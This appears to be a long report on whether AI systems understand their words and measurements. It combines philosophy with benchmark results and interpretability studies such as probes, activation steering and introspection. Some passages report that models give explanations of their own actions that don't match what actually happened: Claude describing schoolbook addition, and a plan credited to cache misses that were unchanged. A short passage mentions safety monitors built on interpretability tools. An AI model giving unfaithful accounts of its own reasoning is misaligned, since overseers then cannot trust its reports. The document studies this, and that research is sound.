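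Others deny that models inherit meaning at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn patterns in what people say about the world, not patterns in the world. But the two are related, since people write "cold" near "ice" partly because ice is cold. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, points out that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense. But so would a child raised among people who spoke only nonsense. The example therefore seems to support the view that models inherit meaning, because it suggests that it matters whether the training text was about something.

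Inherited reference may still be too easy to achieve. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that inheritance can make reference look like just a chain running back through the training data to a person and then an object. A photocopy of a sentence about Napoleon is also about Napoleon, but the photocopier doesn't understand the sentence. Inherited reference could explain how a model's words have meaning without giving any reason to think the model understands them.

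### Training as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on what training selects for. A model that has only learned to predict text seems to have states whose function is to track words. But developers then train chatbots further, often on pairs of answers that people have compared. Suppose judges see the answers "Water at 60 °C can scald a baby" and "Water at 60 °C is safe for a baby", and prefer the true one. Training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. Over many questions, training favours internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states then have the function of carrying information about things such as water. They can sometimes fail at this and still have that function, just as a heart with a defect still has the function of pumping.

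They argue more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can save space by tracking the situation instead of memorizing the descriptions. This is most plausible for narrow subjects with strict rules, such as board games.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that further training directs a model's states towards human beliefs. If every judge wrongly thought that 60 °C was safe, training would reward the model for agreeing. This is a serious problem for judgments that nobody checks, although a pupil whose teacher marks her answers is in the same position. It is less of a problem when success depends on facts about the world. If developers reward an agent for predicting a calibrated thermometer's reading, the agent gains nothing by sharing their mistakes.

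One could also object that the argument proves too much. In a comment on a 2026 post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière summarize their view, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary feedback controller, such as one that regulates heating. Engineers also tune the controller's internal states to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could perhaps accept that the controller represents temperature in a very basic way, since they say that neurons in the visual system can represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

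### What sensors and tools add

Adding sensors to a system doesn't automatically satisfy this demand for history, just as putting the Chinese room inside a robot didn't automatically settle Searle's objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks spoken instructions into simple actions and a separate system carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the actions succeeded, so its words mean what they meant before it had a body. By contrast, developers trained the robot model RT-2 to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training favours internal states that track whatever the robot has to handle.

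The same reasoning applies if an engineer connects a thermocouple to a finished language model. On this view, the connection doesn't give the model's word "temperature" any new meaning, but it does allow the model to report on this particular bath, which no amount of training text could do. A model can therefore have the right history for a concept without any contact with the thing it is describing, and the reverse is also possible. Tools make it harder to say which system has the history, because the sensor, the program that converts the voltage and the language model may each have a different one.

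### The chain of calibrations

Metrologists already have a strict rule about history, called traceability. A reading of 373 kelvins must be linked by a chain of calibrations to the definition of the kelvin, which since 2019 has been based on a fixed value of a physical constant. Comparing such chains with the chains that connect words to things helps to separate the different requirements that a demand for history might involve. This comparison is this report's own and does not come from Coelho Mollo and Millière.

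In both cases, someone can rely on the chain without knowing much about its earlier links. A technician can report a temperature in kelvins without knowing which constant defines the unit, just as a child can talk about Napoleon without knowing who named him. But a chain of calibrations has records and stated uncertainties. If the standard uncertainties from three successive steps are 0.01, 0.1 and 1.2 °C, the total is √(0.01² + 0.1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.2 °C, nearly all of it from the last step. Nobody keeps such records for words, and words can change what they refer to without anyone noticing. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding.

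Lightning in a swamp could also produce a thermocouple and display identical to the calibrated ones in the bath. Its readings wouldn't be traceable, and nobody would be entitled to report them with a stated uncertainty. A technician could fix this in an afternoon by comparing the instrument with a reference thermometer. Even if she adjusted nothing, she would then be justified in relying on it, although it would respond to heat just as it did before. This suggests that the demand for history is appealing partly because history is evidence of reliability. Selection theorists make the stronger claim that history determines what a state means.

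An AI agent with a calibrated thermocouple fully meets the metrologist's demand, but so does the clerk who follows a rulebook without knowing what "°C" means. Traceability shows that the number is about the bath and is in degrees Celsius, but not that whoever writes it has the concept of temperature. The agent could only have acquired that concept from its training text or from training that rewarded accuracy about temperatures. If both kinds of history are in place, the agent meets the demand for the right history about as well as a technician who learned about kelvins from a textbook. The technician has also felt hot water, but requiring that is part of the separate demand for experience.

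### Understanding what one has never felt

When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she isn't correcting the girl's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, and they find it plausible that understanding a grieving person requires some experience of what grief is like. For machines, the argument might go as follows:

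1. Fully understanding grief includes knowing what it is like to grieve.
2. Nobody can know this without having felt grief or something similar.
3. The AI system has never felt anything.
4. So it doesn't fully understand grief.

The third premise is uncertain, since nobody has a generally accepted way to tell which systems have experiences. The second premise may confuse a cause with its effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that feeling love might be the only way to build an internal model of it, but that the understanding would come from the model. In that case, a system that acquired the same model without the feeling would understand love too.

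The first premise is more plausible for some subjects than for others. A surgeon born unable to feel pain could learn what causes it, diagnose appendicitis from it and treat it well, but there still seems to be something about pain that she doesn't know. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room and then sees something red for the first time. Most people feel that she learns something. Some philosophers reply that she learns no new fact and only gains abilities, such as recognizing red by sight and imagining it. A machine with a camera could at least recognize red.

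Some people claim more generally that all understanding involves experience. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. He thinks ChatGPT lacks both this feeling and any direct connection between its words and the world. He admits that nobody knows why a robot with the right connection would need the feeling too.

The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. If people can feel they understand something when they don't, the feeling isn't enough for understanding and shouldn't be treated as a test of it. This doesn't affect the argument about grief, because having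 grieved is a different experience from feeling that one understands grief, and someone who has grieved may still be quite unsure what grief is.

Krzanowski argues that being conscious wouldn't be enough for a machine to mean anything by its words. He imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, and an Egyptologist can read the result, but the copier isn't saying anything. Krzanowski concludes that meaning also requires commitment to the truth of what one represents, so that one's beliefs can be right or wrong by one's own standards.

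Krzanowski's example proves his point about consciousness, as Searle's room already did, since the man in the room is also conscious. But it doesn't show that language models are like the copier. The copier can't answer a question about the inscription or correct a mistake in its content. An AI agent that withdraws a temperature report because its sensor was faulty does something much closer to what he asks for, whether or not the agent is conscious.

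### Whether experience matters for a thermometer

Reading a thermometer seems to require very little experience of heat. Technicians measure liquid nitrogen at −196 °C and molten steel at 1,500 °C without having felt either temperature, and nobody thinks they understand those readings less well than a reading of 40 °C. Feelings of heat can also mislead. John Locke pointed out in the seventeenth century that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. Someone who thinks, as Searle did, that every meaningful state must be at least potentially conscious will still deny that an unconscious machine understands its reading, but that objection would apply equally to a machine doing arithmetic.

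Experience matters more when the question is about the bather. An agent can know from text that water at 60 °C burns skin and that burns hurt, which is enough for it to switch off the heater. But it may not know how bad the pain would be in the way that someone who has been burned does. If a guest asks whether the bath is pleasantly warm, a person can put a hand in the water, while the agent has to rely on what other people have said. It could ask a hundred bathers to rate the water, compare their answers with the thermocouple's readings and learn that most of them like it at about 39 °C. Having calibrated the thermocouple against human feelings, the agent could predict better than many people whether the guest will enjoy the bath, without knowing what a warm bath feels like.

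## What tests of performance and of internal structure have found

The AI agent in the bath is imaginary, but researchers have tested real systems on much of what it has to do, such as calculating a result and reading a gauge. They have also looked inside some models for representations of the world. The best systems are now more reliable at calculating than at interpreting images.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

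For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts in theoretical physics for research calculations whose answers nobody had published, and collected 50. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Five AI agents tried to solve them without hints, once with web search and once without. The researchers graded only the final answers, which were numbers that were hard to guess.

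| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched these solutions once the experts corrected them.

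Many of the problems resemble James Woodward's question about what would happen if things had been different. One is to calculate the Page time, roughly when information starts to come out of a black hole, in a space with four dimensions. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. Astra adapted the equations correctly, whereas Gemini and GLM used the paper's formulas without making the necessary changes. All three could read the paper, so by an ability-based criterion Astra understood it better than the other two.

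The agents ran the test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. Some experts had also used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few solutions leaked. Most agents did nearly as well without web search, which suggests that they had memorized much of the physics literature. Memorization alone wouldn't solve the Page time problem, because the five-dimensional formula doesn't give the four-dimensional answer.

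The test is good evidence of how well agents infer a result from a model and adapt the model to a new case. It is weak evidence of how well they choose what to investigate, because people chose all the problems. Chandra and colleagues report that when they ask agents for new problems, the agents tend to focus on details that physicists find uninteresting, though they haven't measured this impression. The test also required no contact with the physical world. In one problem, about a fluid flowing over a flat plate, an agent can simulate the flow and compute a length without measuring one.

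### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. For another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants.

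The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

Small error rates matter for an instrument because it takes many readings. An agent that reads a gauge once a minute and is right 97% of the time gives about 43 wrong readings a day. If the errors are independent, the chance that four readings in a row are all correct is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. Such a model can explain what steam is and what follows from a mug's being hot, but it sometimes miscounts mugs. In Wilfrid Sellars's terms, it has more trouble with the reliable response than with the concept.

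Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five slightly older models got wrong, so it probably understates how well models do on ordinary easy questions. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) points to the same weakness. It sorts 8,573 failed answers to visual questions by cause, and attributes 53% to misperceiving something visible in the picture, 41% to a wrong inference about something not directly visible, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models got the same task wrong, typically 80% of them made the same kind of mistake. A second model is therefore a poor check on the first, whereas a mercury thermometer is a good check on a thermocouple because the two work differently and are unlikely to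 go wrong in the same way.

### Reading a gauge

As recently as October 2025, the best models read instruments badly. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports a test of 18 models on 1,272 real photographs of 26 kinds of instrument. A reading counted as correct if it fell within a tolerance, such as 62 to 66 psi for a pressure gauge at 64 psi. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 30.2% right. It named the correct unit 96.2% of the time and read most digital displays correctly, but only 31.5% of dials.

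One of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, gave the time as 10:10 for 73% of the real clocks, probably because clocks in advertisements usually show about that time. The positions of the hands can't have had much influence on its answers, which reflected what clocks tend to show.

Newer models read instruments much better. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model for robots that inspect factories. On Google's own test of instrument reading, the previous version succeeded 23% of the time and the new one 86%, or 93% when it could zoom in and run code. The new model enlarges the picture, marks points on the gauge and uses a short program to work out proportions. For example, if the needle is 40% of the way from the mark for 60 °C to the mark for 80 °C, the program gives 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 °C. An engineer can read and check this small measurement model, unlike the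 fitted numbers of a learned instrument.

Moving pointers are harder for models to read. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Motion*, filmed three instruments while a machine moved their pointers at steady speeds, with a digital clock in the picture. They gave the 54 videos to four models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. A model passed if its average error was at most 5% of the instrument's range and its readings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, and only in two settings of one instrument.

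The models often repeated one value while the pointer moved, or held a value and then jumped to another. They read the digital clock almost perfectly, so misreading the time doesn't explain these errors. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models extract a few snapshots instead of following the motion. Over ten runs of one test, Gemini 3 Flash's average error was about 14% of the range, equivalent to 14 degrees on a thermometer that runs from 0 to 100 °C.

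Fu and colleagues also doubt that such models can give traceable readings, because nobody can put mathematical limits on their errors as engineers can for a physical sensor. But a laboratory can calibrate an instrument without knowing how it works, by comparing its readings with a reference. The videos allow this comparison, because people had annotated the correct readings to within 0.5% of the range. A model that passed would have a known accuracy, at least under the conditions in the videos. The four models' problem was simply that their readings were wrong. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reported that two models scored 97.1% on 102 questions that required reading a value off a picture of a chart or table.

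### Choosing where to look

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that take more searching than reading one gauge in the middle of a photograph. A person solves them by looking at a picture again and again, for example to follow a tangled rope to its far end or to count the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

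Agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs did better, scoring between 24.7% and 50.6%. But their programs often failed on realistic pictures, and the agents often didn't notice. An agent that can't see well would struggle to notice an error such as a reading of 85 °C for a boiling bath.

Some later models have done well on a related task, in which a system must act and then look at what has changed. In *SpaceAct* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles from October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% and GPT-6 Astra 84.1%, although seven of the ten models averaged only 25.6%. While these results don't show that either of the two leading models could follow Zhang and colleagues' rope, they do show that a low score from July can't support a general claim that AI systems are unable to observe actively.

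*Seeking in Space* (2026) tests how well models reason about visual evidence separately from how well they gather it, while most tests of this kind combine the two. In one setting, the testers gave models the views along a route chosen to show what they needed, and the best models answered as well as people who had seen the same views. In another setting, the models had to explore and collect the views themselves, and the strongest ones lost most of their points there.

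Some visual judgments are now harder for people than for models. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly judged whether objects lay within a given distance of something 71.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% for GPT-6 Astra, although the people and the model answered different selections of questions. Counting remains difficult for models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models, tested before Astra arrived, all failed on 61.8% of the counting questions in each of three runs. "Visual ability" is therefore too broad a term for deciding whether to trust an AI system with an instrument, and an engineer would need to test the system on that instrument.

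### Success without the right explanation

An agent that understands its measurements should also know why they come out as they do. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, March 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations corresponded to its successes. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by giving instructions to the compiler, which translates a program into machine code. It could see only rough statistics from the processor. In the other, it chose settings for training a neural network and could see directly how the training was going. Each time, it stated a hypothesis about the cause of the problem and then acted on it.

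| Task | The action improved the result | The explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model produced a plan to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. In a case from the other task, the model produced a correct diagnosis that a change of training method had made the training unstable. It then tried a standard remedy, but the network's error on data held back for testing rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

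The first case fails Woodward's test. The program sped up while the cache misses stayed the same, which wouldn't have happened if the model's explanation were right. The model probably succeeded because it had learned from its training text which instructions usually help, just as a cook can know that resting dough improves bread but be wrong about why.

The figures are rough because an explanation counted as right if the statistic it named changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty from such problems at 10 to 15 percentage points. The two tasks also differ in more than how much the model could see. Still, the reversal between them is too large for scoring errors to explain. It means that a good explanation is weak evidence that an agent can act well, and vice versa. People have the same problem to some degree. In 1977 the psychologists Richard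 Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often explain their choices with reasons that had not influenced them.

### A board inside a network

Tests like these can't show whether a model has an internal representation of what it is talking about. The best-known attempt to find one used Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million lists of randomly chosen legal moves. The model never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, but only about one in 10,000 of its moves was illegal. The researchers also trained a model without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still played almost entirely legal moves after that opening, so it can't have been repeating games from its training data.

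Li and colleagues tested whether the model kept track of the board by training a probe, a second and much smaller network that takes the model's internal activity as input and classifies each square as empty, black or white. The probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe on an untrained model misclassified roughly a quarter of them, so most of the information came from what the model had learned, not from the probe.

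The researchers then changed the model's activity until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, and checked which moves the model now treated as legal. The change reduced the average number of errors in its predictions, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach. The internal board therefore meets two conditions of the representational criterion: it corresponds to the real board, and the model uses it.

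A simpler, linear probe at first seemed to fail on the same model. Such a probe estimates a quantity as

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are the numbers in one layer of the network and researchers choose the w's and b to fit known examples. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found in 2023 that it worked very well once they asked it whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" before one move and "the opponent's" before the next. A single set of weights for "black" can't follow a state that reverses every turn. The board had been there all along, recorded in terms that the researchers hadn't thought of.

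Nanda and other colleagues had even stronger evidence for the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 by treating them as rotations. They knew its method in enough detail to remove it. The network still added correctly when they deleted everything except the five circles it uses, and it made many more mistakes when they deleted those circles. But this network had only one layer and did nothing except add.

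Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern, showed how much harder it is to study internal structure in a large model. The researchers trained an additional network to describe the activity in one of Claude's middle layers as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, the longest of which had 34 million. Fewer than 300 patterns were active on a typical piece of text, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Raising the bridge pattern above its normal levels gave good evidence that it can affect what Claude writes, but weaker evidence about what it does at normal levels.

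### A map of Manhattan and a law of gravity

A model can also predict well without a coherent picture of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal. The researchers then tested whether the models had a coherent map. If two routes reach the same junction and have the same destination, a model with such a map should allow the same continuations for both. A model trained on the shortest routes did this for only about one pair of routes in ten.

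The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the model's routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others in impossible directions. Closing 1% of the streets also cut the model's success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random routes did much better on these tests, perhaps because random routes include wrong turns and ways of recovering from them.

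About nine times out of ten, a probe correctly identified which junction the taxi had reached from the shortest-route model's activity. Someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model had a good map.

In 2025 Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan applied the same idea to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions almost perfectly. They wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law, which gives the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

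F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Accurate predictions of orbits couldn't show whether the model had learned anything about forces. A planet's path around its star is close to an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler worked out decades before Newton explained why, and anyone can predict the planet's position by fitting that ellipse, without knowing about forces. The researchers therefore trained the model briefly on a new task, giving it the true force at a small share of the positions and having it predict the force at the others. A model that already represented the masses and distances would need to learn only how to combine them.

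The model's predictions were poor. The researchers then ran the forces it had predicted through a program that searches for the short formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). By this formula, doubling the distance between a planet and its star doesn't change the force, whereas under Newton's law it reduces the force to a quarter. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers ran it on predictions from a system that had access to the true masses and positions, so the procedure did not cause the failure.

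This is strong evidence that the model's accuracy didn't come from Newton's law. The model may still have represented something else about the orbits, such as their shapes, and a short period of retraining might miss knowledge stored in a form that was hard to use. The result also doesn't apply to every AI system. The orbit model was fairly small and trained only on coordinates, while a general model such as GPT-6 Astra can state Newton's law and calculate with it. The experiment matters most for learned instruments. Like the network that learned to convert voltages in a laboratory at 25 °C, the orbit model gave excellent answers for the task it was trained on, but nobody could predict from those answers how it would handle a different task.

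### A model that takes readings of itself

In some experiments, the model is both the instrument and the thing measured. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of their response to a question. They compared each model's accuracy with that of a different model trained on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Llama seemed to have some information about itself that wasn't available from outside. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks.

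Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiment at Anthropic comes closer to a measurement. He first recorded the pattern of activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activity in a context unrelated to the concept and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In successful trials, the model answered yes and named something like shouting. It answered yes before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

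At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Because Lindsey knew what he had inserted, his experiment works like a calibration against a reference, and one can calculate how much the model's reports are worth. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. If the model reports nothing, the chance that there was one is still

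0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%

so its silence is almost worthless. If the model reports an injection, there almost certainly was one. A hundred trials can't exclude a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but even then the chance would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%. The model resembles a smoke detector that misses most fires but seldom goes off without one.

Models give less trustworthy replies to ordinary questions about how they reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the one, rather than the mechanisms they had found inside it. Claude had presumably learned this explanation from text, separately from the method it used. Its reply described addition in general, just as the 10:10 answers described clocks in general.

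For Sellars, an observer must know how reliable its own reports are. These experiments suggest that a model can't yet learn this through introspection. They also show that some models have a little of the access to internal states that Chang-Eop Kim counts as one part of understanding. They don't show that the models experience anything, and Lindsey doesn't claim that they do.

### Structure that a model doesn't use

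Researchers have to test a linear probe on new examples. If a layer contains 4,000 numbers and they fit the probe to 1,000 examples, they can nearly always choose weights that give the right answer every time, even if they assigned the answers at random. A probe that passes the test shows only that the information is present, not that the system uses it. If an agent looks at a bath through a camera, a probe could probably recover the colour of the tiles from its internal activity, but the colour plays no part in the agent's report of the temperature.

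Changing a network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board, is a better test of whether the model uses something. But it can give both false positives and false negatives. A large change can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so its effect is weak evidence of how the network usually works. If two mechanisms do the same job, disabling one may have no effect even though the model was relying on it.

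Tests of performance have a corresponding weakness, because their questions and answers can end up in training data. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and have released only about a fifth of them. Chandra and colleagues published all 50 of their problems, and the solution to one has since appeared in print. If a future model solves all 50, its score won't show whether it calculated the answers or remembered them.

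In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult and that the team was turning to work that could improve safety within 18 months. The team was having more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

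Without a complete account of a large model's internal structure, it is much harder to show that the model fails a structural criterion than that it meets one. Researchers have shown that a model represents the Othello board and uses that representation. But a failed search may only mean that they looked for a representation in the wrong terms, as happened when they looked for black and white discs.
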